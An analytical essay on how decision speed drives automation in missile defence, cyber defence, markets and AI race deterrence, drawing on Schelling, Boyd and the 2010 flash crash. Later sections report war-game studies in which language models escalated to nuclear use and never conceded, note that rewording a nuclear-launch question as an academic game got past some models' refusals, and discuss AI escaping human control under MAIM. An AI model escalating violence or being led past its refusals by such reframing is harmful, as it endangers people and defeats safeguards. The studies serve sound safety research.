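In April 1984 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned the officials behind President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against Soviet missiles, some of them based in space. The officials acknowledged that a boost-phase defence might have to act before the White House could decide, and that a computer might have to make the decision. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president, and asked whether anyone had told Reagan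 that he was out of the decision. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, said that he had not.

Senator Joe Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake that provoked a Soviet attack. Robert Cooper, who ran the Pentagon's advanced research agency, answered that technology might make it impossible for the president to make such a mistake. Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him that Cooper should not be running the programme.

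The same difficulty has returned with Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. His order called for interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles during the boost phase. That phase lasts no longer than it did in 1984, and for some missiles it is now shorter.

The time available for a decision depends partly on how many interceptors a government buys. Suppose a missile burns for 180 seconds and sensors need 45 seconds to detect and track it, which leaves 135 seconds to reach it while it is still burning. An interceptor that averages 4 kilometres per second can reach the missile from up to 540 kilometres away if it launches as soon as the sensors have tracked it.

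| Time allowed for a decision | Reach of each interceptor | Interceptors needed, compared with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 km | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 420 km | 1.7 times as many |
| 60 seconds | 300 km | 3.2 times as many |

The last column assumes that the number of interceptors needed rises as the area each one can cover shrinks. A minute of human judgement is therefore possible, but it would roughly triple the fleet. That would be ruinous, since *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (American Physical Society, 2025) puts the number needed against ten solid-fuelled North Korean missiles at about 16,000. The lack of time comes largely from the decision to intercept in the boost phase. A government could instead wait and attack the warheads later in flight, when it has minutes rather than seconds, although decoys would make them harder to identify.

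A mistake here could be more serious than with Patriot. Rockets that carry satellites look much like missiles in their first minutes, so a false alarm could lead to an attack on a rival's peaceful launch over the rival's own territory. The defence could also encourage a first strike. Davis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, warns about combining weapons that can find and destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces with defences that can stop the rest. He thinks this has "rekindled fears of a surprise attack".

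### "Machine speed" and "hyperwar"

Ship and missile defences respond to something already in the air. Robert Work, the American deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, made a broader case. In a December 2015 speech he described armed forces operating at "machine speed", a phrase that Horowitz explains as getting inside an opponent's decision loop. The next year Work said that the United States would let machines make decisions only where events moved too fast for people to react, as in cyber defence and electronic warfare. But he added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. This is the fifth step of the speed argument, which Work presented as a possibility.

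John Allen, a retired Marine general, and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain went further in *On Hyperwar* (2017), defining hyperwar as conflict in which people make almost none of the decisions, so that responses become nearly instantaneous. Their essay opens with a swarm of drones surprising an American destroyer whose systems are already under cyber attack. The example is persuasive because ships have to react within seconds. It is less clear that a campaign requires the same speed, since forces spend hours moving and finding targets.

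Automating a decision saves the largest share of time where the decision itself takes up most of it. Suppose finding a target takes ten minutes, an officer's approval takes two and the missile's flight takes eight. A machine that approved the strike instantly would cut the total by only a tenth. If a ship needs 5 seconds to detect an incoming missile, 20 to approve a shot and 15 for the interceptor to reach it, instant approval would cut the total by half.

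In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer disputed the wider case for autonomous weapons. They argued that any advantage would be brief because rivals would copy the weapons, leaving both sides less secure than before. In a crisis, autonomous forces close to each other would be under pressure to react at once, perhaps to a false signal. Altmann and Sauer wanted governments to agree on limits before such weapons spread.

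In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz argued that part of the danger comes from what commanders expect. A government that fears losing within hours has a reason to strike early, even if it has never tested whether its enemy's machines are that fast. He also saw a reason for restraint, since commanders want to keep control of their forces and have little use for unpredictable weapons.

Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the result an arms race in speed. Each side removes people from decisions to get ahead, and the other then does the same. If both halve their reaction times, neither gains an advantage, and both have less control over their forces. Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, insists that governments have a choice about this.

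Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite war games in which language models played national leaders. In one set of experiments, all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, though peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. The games were artificial, but they are a reason to doubt that an AI adviser faster than a human one would also be less likely to recommend escalation.

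### Schelling's fear and Boyd's advantage

The case for machine speed owes at least as much to John Boyd as to Schelling. Boyd, an American fighter pilot and later an Air Force colonel, described combat as a contest between two cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, usually called *OODA loops*. In his briefing *Patterns of Conflict* (1986), he advised commanders to go through the cycle faster than the enemy, who would then be responding to a situation that had already changed and would become increasingly confused.

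Schelling's remedy for the fear of surprise attack answers only part of the case for machine speed. A government with that fear can stop hurrying once its weapons can survive an attack, for example in submarines or shelters. But a commander following Boyd still wants to be faster than his enemy, because speed gives him an advantage even when both sides are safe from sudden destruction.

Boyd's theory provides weaker grounds for saying that a government *must* delegate. A commander who decides more slowly than his opponent may be able to compensate with better weapons, more troops or a stronger position, whereas a government that loses its only means of retaliation cannot. Boyd also put great weight on orientation, meaning how people make sense of what they see, so a machine that quickly reaches the wrong conclusion does not get inside an opponent's OODA loop. James Johnson, the critic of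 machine advice in nuclear planning, has argued that accounts of automated OODA loops often neglect orientation.

Citations in this literature mostly fit the division between treating speed as an advantage on the battlefield and treating surprise attack as a danger to deterrence. Allen and Husain define hyperwar by Boyd's OODA loop, and Hawley uses the loop's four stages to describe how Patriot engages a target. Horowitz cites Schelling and Wohlstetter on strategic stability but Robert Work on machine speed. Fujimoto and Benz cite Schelling for the idea that arms control can benefit both adversaries. Scharre compares the race for speed with automated stock trading and cites neither Schelling nor Boyd. Davis does both without separating them, treating speed as an advantage and surprise attack as a danger.

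In this small group, the people who want faster machines draw on Boyd, while Schelling appears mainly in the work of those worried about the consequences. Schelling supplied much of the vocabulary for criticising the argument for machine speed, so it is misleading to present him as the source of that argument.

### The Pentagon's strategy and the quarrel with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (the Pentagon's new name). It treats military AI as a race that the faster side will win, and tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. The strategy calls for the newest commercial models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and one of its main projects is to build AI agents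 for managing battles.

Most of this concerns the speed of buying and adopting AI, which is separate from the speed of a battle. A missile that arrives in 30 seconds is a reason to have a fast interceptor, but not to finish testing it in 30 days. Scharre warned in 2019 that rushing to field systems before competitors could leave every country with unreliable ones. Patriot is an example of what can go wrong. Operational tests had revealed its tendency to misclassify targets before 2003, and the Army had not fully dealt with the problem.

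The strategy also told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to allow two uses of its Claude models: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, granted that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence but said current models were not reliable enough for them. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products the next day, and Hegseth moved to declare the company a risk to the military supply chain.

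The Washington Post, citing a defence official, reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had asked during the negotiations whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The official said Amodei had replied, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. In March the Associated Press reported Michael's own example, in which the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile.

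No published record settles what Amodei said. Even if Michael's account is right, the example supports a much narrower permission than "any lawful use". A 90-second engagement leaves no time for a telephone call, so the contract would have to settle in advance whether the system may fire. But it would only need to permit firing at incoming missiles, as Aegis crews do in their written doctrine. The example gives no reason to let an autonomous weapon hunt for people in a city, where no missile is about to land.

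### Seconds and years in cyber defence

Cyber attacks can be as fast as missile attacks. In January 2003 a self-copying program called Slammer spread across the internet. David Moore and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Congestion then slowed the worm, but it still reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, before any committee could have met to stop it.

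But Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier, and administrators who had installed it did not need to react. Patching is the closest thing in cyber defence to Schelling's protected bombers, and it was available to anyone who knew about the patch and had time to install it.

The time available also depends on the kind of response. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore and other colleagues studied how to contain a slower worm, Code Red. Defenders who blocked the addresses of infected machines would have had to react within about 20 minutes. If they instead filtered out traffic containing the worm's code, they would have had about two hours, because a single filter works against every infected machine, including those not yet identified.

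Other attacks are slow. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese government hackers, had kept access to some American computer systems for at least five years. The agencies believed that the group was preparing to disrupt vital services during a future crisis. Defenders had plenty of time to respond but did not know the intruders were there, so faster reactions would not have helped without better detection.

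Automatic defence is easiest to justify when an error can be undone. A program that disconnects a suspicious computer from a company's network may briefly inconvenience its user, although disconnecting a hospital or a power station could do serious harm. Automatic retaliation is much riskier. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, claimed that the National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that could automatically block attacks and retaliate. He pointed out that attackers often route their traffic through other countries, so the program might hit an innocent country. The agency did not confirm his account. Scharre has similar concerns about military systems in general, since a cyber operation can affect computers all over the world within seconds.

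### Schelling's four conditions in each case

| | Does striking first pay? | Can an attack be ruled out? | Can warning be wrong? | Does waiting destroy the response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ship and missile defence** | Little, for the interceptor itself | Not in wartime | Yes, as in 2003 | Yes, within seconds or minutes |
| **Boost-phase defence** | More, if it can stop a weakened retaliation | No | Yes, space launches look similar | Only this layer of defence |
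| **Autonomous forces** | Perhaps, if they can destroy each other's bases or controls | No | Yes, and deception is likely | Only if the forces cannot survive |
| **Cyber defence** | Often uncertain, since effects are hard to predict | No | Yes, and the attacker may be disguised | Sometimes, but repairs and backups help |

Close-in defence meets the fourth condition most clearly and the first least. Delegation is relatively safe there because an interceptor with a range of a few kilometres gives an enemy little reason to strike first. Autonomous forces that could disable an enemy's air bases would also meet the first condition, so each side would have more to fear from the other's speed. The situation resembles Schelling's more closely when fast machines can do more damage to an enemy who has not attacked.

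### Limits that cost no time

A government can restrict what a machine may do without slowing it down. Aegis can check in a fraction of a second whether an object is low, fast and heading for the ship. A rival whose machines skip this check would not shoot down missiles noticeably faster. This weakens the fifth step of the speed argument, which assumes that restraint means being slower.

Enemies can exploit such limits. An enemy who learns that a ship shoots automatically only at objects faster than 250 metres per second can get a missile through by flying it at 240. Captains therefore have reasons to keep the rules secret and change them often, which makes the rules hard for rivals to trust. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under a 1987 treaty could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring their neutron radiation. They know of no comparable way to check how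 an AI system will behave.

The limits must also allow for a setting between "off" and "fire". In the F-18 case the officer wanted his launchers prepared but still under control, and Patriot in automatic mode had no setting for that. Bombers had one in the 1950s under fail-safe, which let them take off without anyone deciding to attack.

Boost-phase defence is harder to limit. An interceptor over Russia or China will detect ordinary space launches, and a rule that exempts launches announced in advance would also exempt a missile falsely announced as a space launch. The president could switch the defence on only during a crisis, as Soviet leaders could with Perimeter, but that is also when the other side is most likely to take an attack on its rocket as the start of a war.

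In cyber defence, a government could usefully limit automatic action to its own network, letting programs isolate its own computers at once but requiring a person to approve anything that damages someone else's. That would be enough for worms like Slammer, which can be contained without destroying the machines they came from. It would not be enough for an attack that only a counterattack could stop, but a short deadline does not by itself justify letting a program counterattack without approval. That would take more evidence, including good reason to think that the counterattack would work.

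Leaders may also change their minds after approving an action. Scharre recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis American leaders decided to attack if Soviet forces shot down a reconnaissance aircraft over the island. When the Soviets did, the Americans decided against attacking. A machine carrying out the original decision would have attacked without malfunctioning. This is a much smaller problem for a gun that shoots at incoming missiles, since a captain is very unlikely to regret defending her ship against one.

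## What happens when two automated systems react to each other

If only one side has delegated, people on the other side can still hesitate, as American leaders did over Cuba. If both have, two machines are reacting to each other. The spiral in Schelling's second model can still occur, because it requires only that each side's response depend on the other's. The multiplier works the same way for two programs, even though they can't frighten each other as his householder and burglar did.

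Speed mainly affects how long people have to stop the spiral. Suppose each side sets its chance of attacking by mistake at 0.01 plus 1.1 times its rival's chance, the unstable case in the earlier example. Starting from 0.01, the chance passes 50 per cent after 18 adjustments. Governments that adjust once a day would have more than two weeks to notice, while two programs that adjust ten times a second would pass 50 per cent in under two seconds.

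A machine that feels no fear has one less reason to back down. In his 2019 essay *AI Arms and Influence*, the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne imagined a "Universal Schelling Machine" with authority to escalate a confrontation. Schelling had argued that a threat can work because the person making it is not fully in control, like a climber dancing near a cliff edge while roped to his rival. A government that switches on such a machine makes this kind of threat, which should frighten its enemy. But if the enemy has switched on its own machine, neither machine will be intimidated. Payne did not think the two would inevitably escalate to total destruction, but he could not tell at what point either would back down.

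### Scharre's "flash war"

Scharre calls the danger a *flash war*, after the flash crash, a sudden collapse in market prices. He raised it in Foreign Policy (2018) and explained it at more length in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Armed forces now let machines fire automatically in a few tasks, such as missile defence. Competition for speed spreads this along a whole front.
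2. Thousands of drones on each side respond to what the other side's drones are doing.
3. Commanders can change the general instructions, like a coach on the sidelines, but can't intervene in the fighting as it happens.
4. The machines' responses to each other escalate the fighting faster than people can control it.
5. Nobody can call a timeout.

Scharre thinks this would take decades. The fourth step is the least certain, because faster fighting does not necessarily escalate. Two missile defences that react instantly to each other's missiles may run out of interceptors. Fighting escalates only if the machines tend to answer an attack with a larger one, and have the authority and weapons to do so.

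AI Frontiers gives a recent example of fast fighting from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, in which both sides used AI to track targets. Iran tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones could find and destroy them. A military analysis cited in the article called this a "90-second war" taking place over several months. The quick cycle did not set off the kind of sudden escalation Scharre describes, but AI was mainly helping people find targets, so the case is weak evidence about machines with authority to escalate.

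The fourth step is hard to test in advance because governments hide their best military systems from each other. Two rival systems may therefore interact for the first time in a real conflict. In financial markets, rival programs interact every day, and the exchanges record their actions to the millisecond.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff at two regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the official report that September. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints the report's summary, which gives the following sequence for the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index.

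| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund's program started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought about 3,300 contracts, sold about 2,000, and the price fell 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more, and the price fell another 1.7 per cent |
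| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price steadied and then rose |

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. The fund's much simpler program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the fund had used a mixture of manual trading and programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

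The program treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But the high-frequency traders were passing many of the same contracts back and forth, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. If such trading doubles the volume from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program's target rises from 4,500 to 9,000, even though there are no new buyers. The programs together drove the price down even though each followed its own rule correctly.

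By 2:45 the orders waiting to buy were worth less than 1 per cent of what they had been that morning. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange's owner, CME Group, described a drop of 12.75 points in about half a second, on the sale of 1,100 contracts. The drop took less time than a person would need to read the number, and it was about 1.2 per cent of the price.

The high-frequency traders' share of the blame is disputed. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official account had not convinced everyone in the business and that the hot-potato trading might be a "red herring". The regulators' figures suggest that these traders did not cause the crash by selling. On balance, they sold about 2,000 contracts in the worst four minutes, whereas the fund's program had sold about 35,000 by 2:45. From 2:32 to 2:45, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than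 they bought. The case against the high-frequency traders is that their rapid trading made the market look easier to sell into than it was, and that they stopped absorbing sales when buyers were scarce.

### Why five seconds helped

CME Group (2010) argued that the pause worked because it gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so the recovery did not depend on stopping the original seller. The timing of the pause fits CME's explanation well, though no one can know what would have happened without it.

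According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May but might be too short if major news broke. Five seconds may be enough for traders to notice that a price makes no sense, but they would need longer to find out whether a bank had failed. Officers would also need longer to find out whether an attack was real.

Another kind of pause had a much worse effect that afternoon. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell individual shares had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far. When the systems stopped, staff had to work out whether the data were wrong or there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Many firms reduced their trading or withdrew. Orders to buy or sell at any price were then matched with token offers that nobody had expected to be used, and some shares sold for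 a penny and others for as much as $100,000. By 3:00 most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier level.

The exchange's pause stopped everyone at once and gave buyers a chance to return, while the firms' separate pauses protected each firm but left the market with fewer buyers. An army that stops shooting while its enemy continues is more like a firm that pauses on its own.

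### Making a millisecond worthless

High-frequency traders also compete to be faster on ordinary days. The E-Mini and a fund that holds the shares in the same index should rise and fall together. If one moves before the other, a fast trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one at almost no risk. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found that as traders became faster, these opportunities became far shorter but stayed profitable. Each trader therefore still had a reason to pay for more speed. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, gives the example of a private link built in 2010 for $300 million.

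Budish and his colleagues blamed the design of the market. An exchange normally handles orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so a lead of a millionth of a second can decide who gets the trade. They proposed that exchanges instead collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and match them all at a single price. A trader who is a millisecond faster would gain only if the news arrived in the last millisecond before an auction, which would happen about one time in a hundred. Otherwise both traders' orders would enter the same auction and compete on price.

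In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim predicted that such auctions would make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be waiting in the market. Their proposal is close to Schelling's remedy because it makes being slightly late almost harmless without requiring anyone to give up a fast computer.

### Armies have no exchange

An exchange can impose a pause or a batch auction because every trade has to go through its computers. It can stop all traders at the same instant, so nobody gains by continuing while the others wait. Rival armies have no shared system that could stop them both. A government can order its own machines to stop, but not the enemy's, and each side may fear that the other will use a pause to attack. Casualties also can't be reversed afterwards, as trades can.

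Markets are also easier to calm than military crises. Most traders want to make money, so a share that falls to a penny becomes a bargain, and buyers push its price back up, whereas an army that suddenly becomes weak attracts an attack.

Governments could agree on some rules in advance. Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement that American and Soviet navies used to avoid dangerous encounters at sea. It might specify how close a drone may come to another country's drones, or what signal it must give before turning away. Such rules could prevent many incidents, but there would still be no outside authority to stop two systems that had already started shooting.

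Distance, like a batch auction, can reduce the advantage of reacting faster. If drones flying at 50 metres per second attack from a kilometre away, the defender has 20 seconds to respond, and deciding two seconds sooner saves a tenth of that time. From 50 kilometres away, the drones take almost 17 minutes to arrive, and two seconds hardly matter. Each side can also see where the other's forces are. Cyber operations have no comparable distance. Scharre expects militaries to adopt AI fastest and most dangerously there, and a flash war is easier to imagine between two programs on connected networks than between two armies that have to move.

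### Language models as national leaders

Several studies have put language models in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis. Payne (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in *AI Arms and Influence*, which shares its title with his earlier essay. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries were nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals.

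On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice until both had chosen. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. At nuclear levels there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would push the chosen action one to three steps higher, and only the side responsible would know it was an accident.

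| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These rates are high, but the first column may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons. On Payne's scale, threatening to destroy cities ranks above a small nuclear strike, so a model could pass the level for tactical use just by making a threat. The press also widely reported a figure of 95 per cent. Payne gives it in one place for games with nuclear signals from both sides, such as alerts, and in another for games with tactical nuclear use, which is far more alarming.

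GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, the top of the scale, but accidents twice pushed its lesser actions to that level. Gemini chose it once. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. When one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

Payne's rules encouraged this behaviour by giving territory to whichever side escalated further. A model playing to win had little reason to concede, and good reason to answer a nuclear threat with a bigger one. The results show that these models would use nuclear weapons to win such a game, but they do not show what the models would advise a government whose cities could be destroyed.

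Comparing pairs of models is more useful for understanding how two systems react to each other. In one scenario, three allied countries were watching whether a leader would back down.

| Players | Highest level reached | Length of game |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude and Gemini** | Threat to destroy major cities | 16 turns |
| **GPT-5.2 and Claude** | Nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland | 19 turns |
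| **GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2** | Announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration | 40 turns, the maximum |

The same crisis ended differently depending on who was playing, much as stability in Schelling's model depends on how both sides react. Each row shows a single game, though, and another run could have had another outcome.

### What the deadlines changed

GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often when a game had a deadline. In the open-ended games, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time and never beat another model. When games ended after 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won 75 per cent of the games. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another, so safety tests should include time pressure.

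This is a good reason for broader testing, but it is weaker evidence about machines that have to react in seconds. The deadlines limited the number of turns, and nothing suggests that the models had less time to think on each one. Whoever held more territory at the deadline won, so a losing side had nothing to gain by holding back on its last turn, even if it had plenty of time to think.

The deadline games also had different stories, as Payne acknowledges. In one, the models read that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in this scenario. Because the prompt already contained these claims, the game could not test whether a model would conclude by itself that striking first was advantageous and waiting was fatal.

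Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than people would be. He cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that made this comparison in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, and changes in how the researchers described the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior.

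In the same year, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The newer models Payne tested often escalated too, but his longer games showed large differences between models, and between the same model's behaviour with and without a deadline. A single label such as "aggressive" or "cautious" now looks inadequate to describe how these models behave.

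Wording can also determine whether a model answers at all. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of nine models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about launching nuclear weapons. All nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. The researchers then changed only the language of the prompt to see whether it affected the choice. Only one of the two countries in the game had nuclear weapons, so a model that launched them could not have been acting from fear of a nuclear first strike.

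In the simulations, a language model playing a president reads a story and picks from a list of actions, whereas missile defence software reads radar data and has far fewer options. The simulations are therefore most relevant to AI that advises leaders or summarises a crisis for them, and of little help in predicting how two swarms of drones would behave.

### Machines that wait

Machines could also be designed to wait longer than people would. The stop that ended the fall in the E-Mini was automatic, and no official could have stepped in within half a second. The exchange had decided beforehand which price movements would trigger the stop. Armed forces could build similar limits into their systems, for instance by programming drones to pull back and wait for orders after firing a certain number of shots.

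A machine does not get tired or worry about looking weak, so it can apply the same standard of evidence on the tenth night of a crisis as on the first. Its designers could also make it answer each attack with a slightly smaller one. In Schelling's model, one side can keep the rivalry stable by reacting mildly enough, even if the other overreacts, so a government could benefit from such a machine even if its rival has not built one.

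The long game between two copies of GPT-5.2 is a small piece of evidence for this. Neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, though one was slowly losing territory. But the same restraint did badly against Claude, which learned that it could escalate safely. Payne's scoring put restraint at a particular disadvantage, but a real enemy might exploit it too. An automated system that holds back therefore needs forces that can survive an attack and still respond.

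Governments would also have to want machines that wait before acting. A government that fears losing its missiles within minutes will probably set its machine to act quickly. Even a cautiously programmed machine can receive alarming data from nervous or ambitious people. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the chance of an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. Scharre says KGB officers had an incentive to send in reports regardless of quality, so the system worked from bogus data.

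AI may do more to encourage patience by making surprise attacks harder to prepare. Scharre points out that drones over the front in Ukraine make it hard for either army to gather forces for an assault unseen. American intelligence also detected Russia's preparations for the 2022 invasion. A government that can watch its rival's army assemble over several weeks has less reason to answer the first alarm in seconds. But the same sensors might reveal the hidden missiles that allow a government to wait.

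## The speed argument in the race to build advanced AI

People who write about the race to build advanced AI often conflate two claims. The first is that a state may fear a rival's lead so much that it attacks or sabotages the rival's project. The second is that firms and states that keep slow human oversight will lose to those that drop it. Only the second is directly about delegation. But a government that expects to be dominated by any rival that finishes first has a reason to drop anything that slows it down, including oversight.

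### A lead that nobody could reverse

The fear of a rival's AI project usually rests on the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological lead big enough to let its owner dominate the world. Here the lead would be in building *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which would match people at most kinds of mental work, or *superintelligence*, which would far exceed them.

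A small lead could become decisive if AI took over improving AI. Suppose two projects are three months apart, and the leader's research then speeds up tenfold. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader will have made thirty months of progress at the old rate. Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that, on this argument, the winner would then use its systems to build better ones and to strengthen its cyber attack and defence. If it could also disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, they would have no way to resist.

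James Fearon, whose bargaining theory explained how an advantage in striking first can cause war, thinks this last step is very unlikely. He argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that an attacker could not test a disarming strike under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its warheads. So even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological weapons.

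Others doubt that reaching some point first would decide the race. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares it to a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies. A few months' lead in research matters much less in such a contest. But leaders may act on the belief that a lead would be decisive, even if that belief is wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that the mere fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm one's country could motivate an attack.

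### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* tried to turn this fear into a form of deterrence, which it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

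1. A state learns that a rival is close to building AI that could dominate other countries or escape human control.
2. Either outcome threatens the state's survival, so it prepares to sabotage the project.
3. It can begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or their power supply.
4. The rival knows that it cannot protect its project from all of this.
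5. It therefore gives up its bid for dominance, and other states hold back for the same reason.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought AI powers were already close to this situation. They wanted governments to make it safer by telling each other how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what went on inside them.

MAIM resembles Schelling's exchange of hostages, with data centres in place of cities, but the temptation to strike first is stronger. Destroying a city does not disarm the enemy, whereas sabotaging a rival's AI project sets back what the attacker fears and may put the attacker in the lead. The victim can still retaliate, since its hackers and missiles do not depend on the data centre it lost, and this may be enough to deter the attack.

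*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds some merit in the idea, because mutual deterrence would slow both sides down. But it doubts that sabotage could stop AI progress permanently, and it warns that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile attack, a dangerously unstable situation. Schelling's advice to protect whatever the enemy might attack could therefore backfire, because better security would leave a frightened rival with only violent options.

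### What would trigger an attack?

A government that plans to sabotage dangerous AI projects must be able to recognise them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal suggests. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what software is running inside, or whether developers have found a way to train a much better model on the same chips. As in Schelling's second model, the government may attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. It has no past superintelligence projects from which to judge how likely either mistake is.

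*Refining MAIM*, an essay in a series by individual authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that deterrence also requires a threshold, a level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent AI smarter than people. If the threshold is too high, the project may succeed before anyone acts, and if it is too low, a state would have to threaten ordinary commercial research.

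The essay compares MAIM with a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for an international ban on frontier AI development and said participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." A treaty could at least specify in advance what it prohibited, whereas under MAIM each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worried most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems improve AI with little human help. That may be a poor threshold for an attack because companies can approach it gradually. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic had used its own models to make the ratings.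 A rival would find it hard to decide which percentage justified an attack, and might consider each increase too small to fight over.

*The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* objects on more theoretical grounds that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would benefit from changing only their own. This is too strong as a general claim, because every game with a finite number of players and choices has such an equilibrium. But in some games the equilibrium requires players to choose at random, and a system in which states sabotaged each other unpredictably would hardly be stable deterrence.

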